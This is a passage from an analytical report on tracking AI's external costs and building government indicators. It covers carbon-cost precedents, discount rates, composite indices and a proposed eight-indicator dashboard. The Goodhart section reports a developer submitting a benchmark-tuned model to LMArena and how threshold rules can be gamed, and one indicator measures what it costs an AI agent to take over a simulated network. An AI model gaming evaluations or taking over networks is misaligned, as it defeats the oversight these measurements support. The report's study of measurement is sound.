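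The ratios depend heavily on disputed assumptions, but the order of the industries hardly does.

| Damage divided by value added | Coal power | Livestock | Trucking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Pollution kills more people | 4.83 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| Equal value for deaths at all ages | 5.63 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| Value of a statistical life of $2 million instead of $6 million | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
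| Value of a statistical life of $10 million | 3.63 | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Coal's ratio is about four times that of livestock in every row. Deaths make up most of the damage from air pollution, so a new assumption about deaths raises or lowers every industry's figure by a similar proportion. A government could therefore rank the industries without agreeing on the value of a life. The ranking of AI's external costs can depend on that value, because the costs are of different kinds. Doubling the value of a life would nearly double the health cost of power-plant exhaust but leave the cost of checking invented legal citations unchanged, so it could change which problem looked larger.

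According to the study, subtracting external costs from GDP can count some of them twice. If smoke from a power plant ruins a farmer's berries, GDP already reflects the loss because the farmer sells fewer berries, although the accounts attribute it to farming rather than power generation. By the same reasoning, if AI-written spam forces a company to hire more staff to sort its mail, the cost already reduces the company's value added, and subtracting it again would count it twice. Lost health and privacy never appeared in GDP, so subtracting them would not cause this problem.

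Even this method has not led to official accounts in the United States. The Bureau of Economic Analysis developed environmental accounts in 1994, but Congress stopped the work. Muller and colleagues wrote in 2011 that no national statistical agency had linked pollution damage to industries. They argued that full accounts require permanent staff and access to confidential data, which only a government agency has.

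### The precedent of carbon

Carbon dioxide should be an easier case, because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. The United States had an official estimate of that damage, the social cost of carbon, for more than a decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes how the estimate changed.

| Administration | Cost per ton | Discount rate | Whose harm |
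|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | $50 | 2.5% | The world's |
| Trump, 2019 | $1 to $8 | 7% and 3% | Americans' |
| Biden, 2021 | $89 | 2.5% | The world's |
| Biden, 2023 | $140 to $380 | 2.5% to 1.5% | The world's |

The 2019 figures come from a rule on power plants, and the others are for carbon emitted in 2030. The figures are in dollars of different years, but inflation explains only a small part of the differences.

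The interagency working group responsible for the number was no more stable. Barack Obama's administration set it up in 2009, Donald Trump disbanded it in 2017, Joe Biden restored it in 2021 and Trump disbanded it again in 2025. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent agencies *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (2025). In it, he repeated the order's complaint that the calculation had a poor scientific basis and had become political. Agencies may now use such a figure only where the law requires one, and Clark predicted that these cases would be "few to none", as quoted in Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025).

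Some of the earlier changes came from decisions about whose harm to count. Most of the damage from American emissions happens abroad, so counting only domestic harm makes the figure several times smaller. The choice of discount rate affects the figure about as much.

### How the discount rate drives the result

A discount rate converts future damage into its value today:

Value today = future damage / (1 + rate)^years

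The table applies the formula to $1,000 of damage.

| Discount rate | Damage in 10 years | Damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $508 | $1.15 |
| 3% | $744 | $52 |
| 2% | $820 | $138 |
| 1.5% | $862 | $226 |

Cutting the discount rate from 7% to 2% raises the present value of damage ten years away by about 60%, and that of damage a century away 120-fold. Much of the harm from carbon dioxide lies decades or centuries ahead, so the choice of rate can affect its estimated cost more than most of the climate science does.

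The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative research organisation, supports a 7% discount rate because American shares have returned about that much over two centuries. At that return, $1.15 invested today would grow to $1,000 in a hundred years, so spending more than $1.15 now to prevent $1,000 of damage then would seem wasteful. But the argument works only if someone really invests the money for a century and then gives it to the people who suffer the damage. *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, an essay from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, objects more fundamentally that market returns are a poor guide to what one generation owes another. There is no consensus on what should replace them.

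The estimated cost of carbon also depends on the models and methods used. According to *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, the agency's 2023 estimate for carbon emitted in 2030 was $140 a ton at a 2.5% discount rate and $230 at 2%. The working group's estimate had been $89 at 2.5%, in the same year's dollars. Newer models and methods raised the figure by about 57%, and the lower rate raised it by another 64%. Resources' *When Put to the Test, Higher Social Cost of Carbon Stands Firm* reports that the Heritage Foundation's own calculation at 2.5% gives $119, more than twice the Obama-era figure.

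The discount rate would barely affect the cost of court time lost to AI this year, but it would largely determine any estimate of AI's harm to future generations. If a newly elected government changed the rate, a total that included both could change several-fold even if nothing about AI had changed.

AI also lacks the physical records that both precedents started from. Muller and colleagues had a national inventory that assigned each source of emissions to an industry, and decades of research on how many people a given amount of pollution kills. Climate economists had a common unit, the ton of carbon dioxide. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the token, but a thousand tokens can make up a recipe or a fraudulent email, and no research connects a quantity of tokens to a quantity of harm. A better unit would help, though the history of the carbon figure suggests that governments would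 disagree about what price to put on it.

### A proposal for government monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), the researcher Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked on the AI Index, proposed that governments build the missing records themselves. Governments would track AI continuously instead of calling in experts whenever a problem arose. Officials would test systems already on the market for bias and other faults, and follow research to see which abilities were likely to arrive next.

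Whittlestone and Clark's main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Both were occasional audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously. They suggested starting with small projects, such as a national record of harm from AI or a count of the economic tasks for which firms use it. Each project should answer a question that matters to a particular policymaker, since a measurement office with no link to decisions would achieve little.

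They predicted that companies would exploit the lack of such monitoring to release AI with external costs that governments had no tools to address. They also expected that governments would be caught by surprise and pass hurried laws, and that private companies would fund measurement that suited their commercial interests.

Governments have since built parts of the system. The US Census Bureau surveys firms' use of AI every two weeks, Britain tests the most capable models, and California requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These projects cover use, abilities and rare disasters but leave out most everyday external costs, so much of the gap that worried Whittlestone and Clark remains.

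It is harder to say whether companies have exploited this. Model developers disclosed far less about environmental costs in 2025 than in 2022, which fits the prediction. But households in Ohio risked paying for underused power lines even though the data centres there had meters, because the problem was the rules on who pays. External costs went unaddressed, as predicted, but missing data was only one of the reasons.

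The prediction about private measurement has proved more accurate. Many of the most useful figures on AI now come from companies, including ADP's payroll records, Ramp's data on corporate spending and Anthropic's estimates of how much of its own research Claude leads. Companies do publish some figures that don't make them look good. But Anthropic decided which parts of METR's assessment the public could read, and a government monitor would not have to let a company make that decision.

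Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to study only what an ordinary customer could buy, without special access to companies' internal information. That limit looks too strict now that developers use powerful models internally before releasing them, and California's reporting law already goes beyond it.

### The case against a single figure

The lack of an agreed total may not matter much, and publishing one could do harm. The strongest support for this view comes from the Center on Global Energy Policy essay, written by an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimate of the social cost of carbon. The economist now thinks that no meaningful estimate is possible, because the result depends on how economies and technologies will develop over centuries. The models also leave out effects such as migration and conflict, and can produce almost any number if an analyst replaces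 one reasonable assumption with another. False precision may damage public trust in the sound science behind climate policy.

Other governments manage without the figure. Britain stopped using it in 2009 and began valuing emission cuts in line with its climate targets, and the European Union justifies strict rules without putting a price on climate damage. Britain's approach required legally binding targets. The United States has no such targets for carbon, and no country has them for AI's external costs as a whole.

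The main danger of having no figure is that officials will treat the cost as zero. The author replies that "unquantifiable does not mean small", and that governments try to prevent nuclear war without estimating what it would cost. This is true, but the Trump administration has used the weaknesses of the carbon figure as one of its reasons for rolling back climate rules. A published total for AI could mislead people too. It would probably consist mostly of damage from electricity use, because analysts can estimate that, and readers could easily assume that the missing harms are zero.

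A government could instead report each harm in its own unit, such as deaths from exhaust, hours of court time or error rates for different groups. The facial recognition tests reported error rates, and IBM changed its product without anyone agreeing on the dollar value of a wrong match.

Courts can also put a price on harm case by case. Jenkins and Nericcio describe a lawsuit against Facebook by content moderators who had developed psychological trauma from watching violent material. It ended in 2021 with a $52 million settlement for about 14,000 people. Each received $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000 more. The settlement did not require agreement on the social cost of content moderation. But the moderators knew who employed them and what they had seen, while someone who loses savings to a scam using a cloned voice may never find out whose model produced the voice.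 Insurers can use repeated claims to set premiums, which gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but this works poorly for disasters that would bankrupt both the company and its insurer.

A tax doesn't need an exact price either. The gas-turbine firm described at the start did $20 of harm with each batch of computing. The table shows what happens if the government sets the tax at the wrong level.

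| Tax per batch | Batches a day | Daily loss to society compared with the best tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $400 |
| $10 | 80 | $100 |
| $20 | 60 | $0 |
| $30 | 40 | $100 |
| $40 | 20 | $400 |

In this example, a tax set at half the true damage removes three quarters of the waste, and any tax below twice the true damage is better than none. Estimates of the damage from a terawatt-hour of data-centre electricity in Ohio ranged from $57 million to about $171 million. If demand behaved roughly as it does in the example, a tax at the bottom of that range, 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, would be an improvement whichever estimate was right.

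Faivre and Cen add that taxing something measurable spares legislators from having to settle what counts as AI. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A tax on electricity encourages companies to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand more predictable. Either could also lead them to move their computing, along with its exhaust, to a place with lower taxes.

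A government can set a tax safely below the damage only where it is confident that the damage exceeds some minimum. For the sales that firms lose when their rivals lay off workers, the right tax could be zero, so no positive tax is sure to be below the damage.

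## Assembling a small set of indicators and testing it

A government that reports each external cost in its own unit still has to decide which numbers to publish and how many. Several organisations already publish sets of AI indicators, and their choices and omissions are a useful starting point.

### Three existing designs

Epoch AI's dashboard leads with six numbers, one for capability and five for inputs. One of the five is the time it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, about two years, which makes construction an unusually early signal. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), and Epoch expects one of Meta's sites to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

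The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes three dashboards, covering young people's jobs, the adoption of AI, and signs of an economic transformation. It organises its work around five questions about employment and wages, output, benefits to consumers, skills, and how people use AI. One question is whether standard statistics miss some of AI's benefits, but no question covers whether they also miss costs to third parties.

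Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* has nine chapters and hundreds of data series. It estimates that training Grok 4 released 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, and that answering questions with GPT-4o uses 1.3 to 1.6 million cubic metres of water a year. It gives these harms in physical units but values the benefits to American consumers at $172 billion a year, so the two can't be compared directly. At $50 to $190 a ton, the carbon from training Grok 4 did between $3.6 million and $13.8 million of damage. The water is harder to convert to dollars because the damage would need a separate estimate for every site.

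| | Epoch AI | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | AI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six headline numbers | Three dashboards | Nine chapters |
| Main subjects | Inputs and capability | Jobs, growth and adoption | Almost everything, including incidents and public opinion |
| Main omissions | Use, jobs, output and harm | Capability, safety and harm | A short list of what matters most |
| Costs to third parties | None | None | Emissions, water and incident counts |

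A risk body would get the most from Epoch's numbers, and a central bank or labour ministry from Stanford's. They could not tell from either set whether AI was harming bystanders. They might be able to tell from the AI Index, but it appears once a year and they would have to know where to look.

### One number or several

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, describes a long dispute over these indices. Supporters think a single figure can capture something real and will attract the attention of journalists and politicians. Opponents would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

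An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. The usual method first converts each indicator to a score from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

| Invented indicator | Worst and best values | Year 1 | Year 2 | Score, year 1 | Score, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks that AI agents can complete | 0% and 100% | 20% | 60% | 20 | 60 |
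| Productivity growth | 0% and 4% | 1.6% | 2% | 40 | 50 |
| Health damage from data centres | $50 billion and $0 | $10 billion | $25 billion | 80 | 50 |

With equal weights, the composite rises from 46.7 to 53.3, so AI appears to be making the country better off. If health damage counts for half and the other two indicators for a quarter each, it falls from 55 to 52.5. Both weightings are easy to defend, but the trend changes direction when the weight on health damage passes about 45%.

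The worst and best values act as hidden weights. If the statisticians had set the worst value for health damage at $30 billion instead of $50 billion, its score would have fallen from 67 to 17 between the two years, and the equally weighted composite would have stayed at 42.2. The formula also implies a trade-off between health and AI capability that few people would accept if asked directly. In the original version with equal weights, an extra $1 billion of health damage lowers the health score by two points, and the composite recovers fully if AI agents learn to do another 2% of office tasks.

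*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a composite published by Stanford's AI Index team that ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators of AI activity. For 2023 the United States scored 70, China 40 and Britain 27. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the medians. They considered education and responsible AI important, but gave them less weight because the data covered too few countries. The responsible AI score counts only papers submitted to conferences. More mentions of AI in parliament can raise a country's score, but none of the 42 indicators measures harm.

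Users can change the weights with sliders. This is a fair response to disagreement, but two users can produce different rankings from the same data.

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations introduced in 1990, is the best argument for composites. It combines health, education and income. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* explains that each is scored between fixed limits, such as 20 and 85 years for life expectancy, and that the index is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product). This makes it harder for a country to offset a very bad result with good ones. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.62.

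The index conveys a large claim more quickly than a dozen separate charts would. The foreword to the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) *Human Development Report 2025* says that decades of progress have "flatlined". The headline score leaves out inequality, and adjusting for it lowers the world's score by 22%, according to UNDP. But UNDP also publishes the adjusted index, so readers can see both.

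The Human Development Index works as a composite because nearly everyone wants longer lives, more schooling and higher incomes. People agree less about which changes in AI indicators are good. A hospital might welcome a jump in capability that alarms an organization monitoring AI risk. A composite can still be useful within one subject when its parts all measure roughly the same thing, as they do in Epoch's capability index. A short dashboard of separate indicators is better for covering several subjects.

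### An illustrative set of eight

The following set is an illustration. No agency has adopted it, and another author could reasonably replace half the rows.

| Subject | Indicator | Latest reading | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Risk body |
| Capability | Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 in November 2026 | Risk body |
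| AI research | Share of a leading company's AI research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | Risk body |
| Output | Change in the productivity growth gap between industries exposed to AI and others | No clear change | Central bank |
| Jobs | Employment shortfall for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | 19% in June 2026 | Labour ministry |
| Social effects | Share of people who use AI for emotional support every day | 15% in the Global Dialogues | Health ministry |
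| Safety | Cost for an AI agent to take over a standard simulated company network | No regular series yet | Risk body |
| External costs | Partial account, in ranges | See the next table but one | Finance and environment ministries |

Chip sales replace training compute because developers are disclosing less about their training runs, and because chips also power experiments and everyday use. The set omits METR's time horizon because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and incident counts because they depend heavily on press coverage. The social indicator is a compromise. It shows how many people might be affected by relying on a chatbot, but not whether relying on one is harmful or helpful.

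The next table scores each row on the criteria for a good indicator. The scores are judgements about the current data.

| Indicator | Validity | Timeliness | Attribution to AI | Coverage | Resistance to gaming | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Capability index | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Research led by AI | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |
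| Productivity gap | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Young workers' jobs | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Emotional support | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Network takeover | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| External costs | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |

Adding up each row would create another composite with the same problems. The share of research led by AI would score poorly in such a total, but a risk body should keep it because nothing else measures the change the body most needs to know about. The best way to improve the set would be for every leading developer to publish that figure using the same definitions. The productivity gap, by contrast, comes too late to serve as a warning, but it can show whether the earlier signals led to anything.

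### External costs as a list

| Harm in the United States | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Health and climate damage from AI's electricity, 2025 | $1.5 billion to $13 billion | AI's share of data-centre power, the carbon price, and how many people pollution kills |
| Unused power lines and plants that households pay for | No national estimate | How regulators divide costs |
| Court time spent on citations that AI invented | No estimate in hours | Cases that nobody notices |
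| Tax lost when displaced workers don't find new jobs | No estimate | How many people AI has displaced, and for how long |
| Catastrophic risk | No estimate | The probability |

The low end of the range in the first row is based on Muller's lowest estimate of the damage from all data centres, $10 billion, and on the assumption that AI uses 15% of their power. The high end is based on $42 billion, the estimated damage with heavier use and deadlier pollution, and on an AI share of 30%.

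A total for this table would repeat the first row, because the other four rows have no figures. If the gaps are left visible, a government can see which research to pay for. The gap for court time should be the cheapest to fill, since a few courts could ask their staff to log the hours for three months.

### Would the set have moved from 2020 to 2026?

A backtest shows what an indicator would have recorded in the past. The values of a useful set of indicators should have changed between 2020 and 2026, when AI went from a specialist tool to something a billion people use.

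Training compute, which the set leaves out, would have been surprisingly uninformative because its growth rate held steady at about fivefold a year. Chip sales were more informative because their growth rate changed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. The capability index also rose, from 122 for the best model in March 2023 to 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI's progress. The record was about 161 in June, so the index gained roughly 13 points in five months, about twice the usual pace.

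The jobs indicator would have picked up the fall in young people's employment after 2022, but it would also have given a false signal in 2020, when young workers in the most exposed jobs gained 13 points on those in the least exposed for reasons unrelated to chatbots. A ministry using the indicator then might have concluded that AI was creating jobs for beginners. The productivity gap would not have given a signal in either direction.

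Most of the other rows don't go back far enough. Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads start at 1% in March 2026 and rise to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% over the next five months. Six months of data can't show how the indicator behaves in a quiet period. The external cost estimates for 2023 and 2025 shouldn't be joined into one series, because Han and colleagues' $6.7 billion covers only health, while Muller's $24.6 billion includes climate damage. Most of the apparent increase could come from the change in method.

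Backtests make indicators look more useful than they would have been at the time. Epoch launched its capability index in 2025, so nobody could have consulted it in 2023, and Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds models or benchmarks. An author who picks indicators in late 2026 also already knows which ones moved. Future tests can avoid both revised scores and hindsight if the publisher archives each reading as it first appeared and records now what it expects each indicator to do over the next two years.

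### Thresholds and decisions

An indicator is worth publishing if some value of it would change what someone does. The simplest test is to ask the intended users, before they see the data, what they would do if the number doubled. A central bank would probably do nothing if chip sales alone doubled, so chip sales don't belong in its version of the set.

The user should also say in advance how large a change would trigger action, because people who set the threshold later tend to choose one that supports what they already wanted. For example, the shortfall in young workers' employment grew by four percentage points in about a year. A ministry that had promised to expand retraining after a three-point rise would now have to act, while one that had chosen five points would not. A ministry that chose between those thresholds after seeing the four-point figure would in effect be deciding whether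 to expand retraining.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker is the best existing example of fixed thresholds, since it labels every reading by the same published cut-offs. But nobody has to do anything when a reading becomes "strong". Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress does have consequences, but people can disagree about whether it has happened.

Thresholds also cause false alarms. If each of eight indicators has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by accident, and the indicators are independent, at least one will do so in about a third of all updates. Requiring two crossings in a row cuts that to about 2%, provided that errors are independent from one month to the next, but it delays the alarm by one update. A labour ministry can usually wait another month, but a risk body may not be able to.

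Published forecasts help distinguish new developments from the continuation of a trend. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Mogensen and Stockton describe, asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters what will happen in six months, one year and five years. Its questions include whether companies will report hiring more slowly because of AI. When METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project could use their earlier forecasts to measure how unexpected this was. Globaia reports that three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of such a pace below 4%.

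### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once rewards or rules depend on it. The AI benchmark LMArena provides a clear example. Visitors to its website compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, LMArena ranked Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick second, but Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released to the public. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

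Visitors really did prefer the experimental model's answers, but its score didn't reflect the product that people could use. A good ranking brought publicity, so Meta had a reason to enter the model most likely to win votes. Stanford HAI adds more broadly that independent tests don't always confirm the results developers report.

Legal thresholds create similar incentives. A developer just below 10²⁶ operations can stop training and instead have the model compute for longer when people use it, which California's law doesn't count. If a government required an inspection once AI led half of a company's research, the company could lower the reported share without changing the research by asking staff to write slightly more detailed instructions, so that more tasks counted as collaboration.

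Some defences against manipulation take little effort. A tester can insist on testing the version that customers get and keep part of the test secret. A publisher can also compare each indicator with another that nobody has a reason to manipulate. If a model's benchmark scores rise sharply but it does no better on real freelance projects, the benchmark has probably stopped measuring what it used to. Payroll records are relatively safe, because no firm would hire or dismiss people to improve a national statistic.

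### Checking company figures

Anthropic tested the method behind its 26% figure. Claude's ratings of how much AI contributed to a task matched staff members' ratings exactly 59% of the time, and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. So Claude is not obviously a worse judge than people, but the levels are vague, and a difference of one level can move a task in or out of the headline figure.

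Anthropic still chose the tasks, the scale and the test. METR's visit was more independent, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. According to Globaia, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusions about it. An auditor with legal powers could decide for itself what to examine. It should be able to say publicly whether a company's figure is right, without having to publish everything.

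Independent publishers need checking as well. Globaia says on its page that training compute grows fivefold a year and also that it doubles every nine months, which would be 2.5-fold a year. Nine months is Epoch's doubling time for the chips sold each quarter, so someone may have confused the two series. Readers can catch such errors when publishers link to the original data.

### When to retire an indicator

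Globaia replaced one of its indicators in November 2026. It had used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to compare models since 2023, but a new version of that index scored only the newest models, so the long-run comparison no longer worked. The site switched to Epoch's index and explained why.

When a publisher launches an indicator, it should set the conditions for retiring it, because people will have grown used to the indicator by the time it fails. It could reasonably retire the indicator if the best models get nearly everything right, a change of definition breaks the series, independent checks repeatedly contradict it, or no user can name a decision it has influenced in three years.

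The publisher should then run the old and new versions side by side for a while. When the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025, it could have kept asking half the firms the old question for a few months. If 12% had said yes to the old question and 24% to the new one, analysts would have known that the wording alone doubled the figure. If no replacement is ready, the publisher should leave the row empty and explain why, because an empty row is better than a familiar number that no longer means anything.
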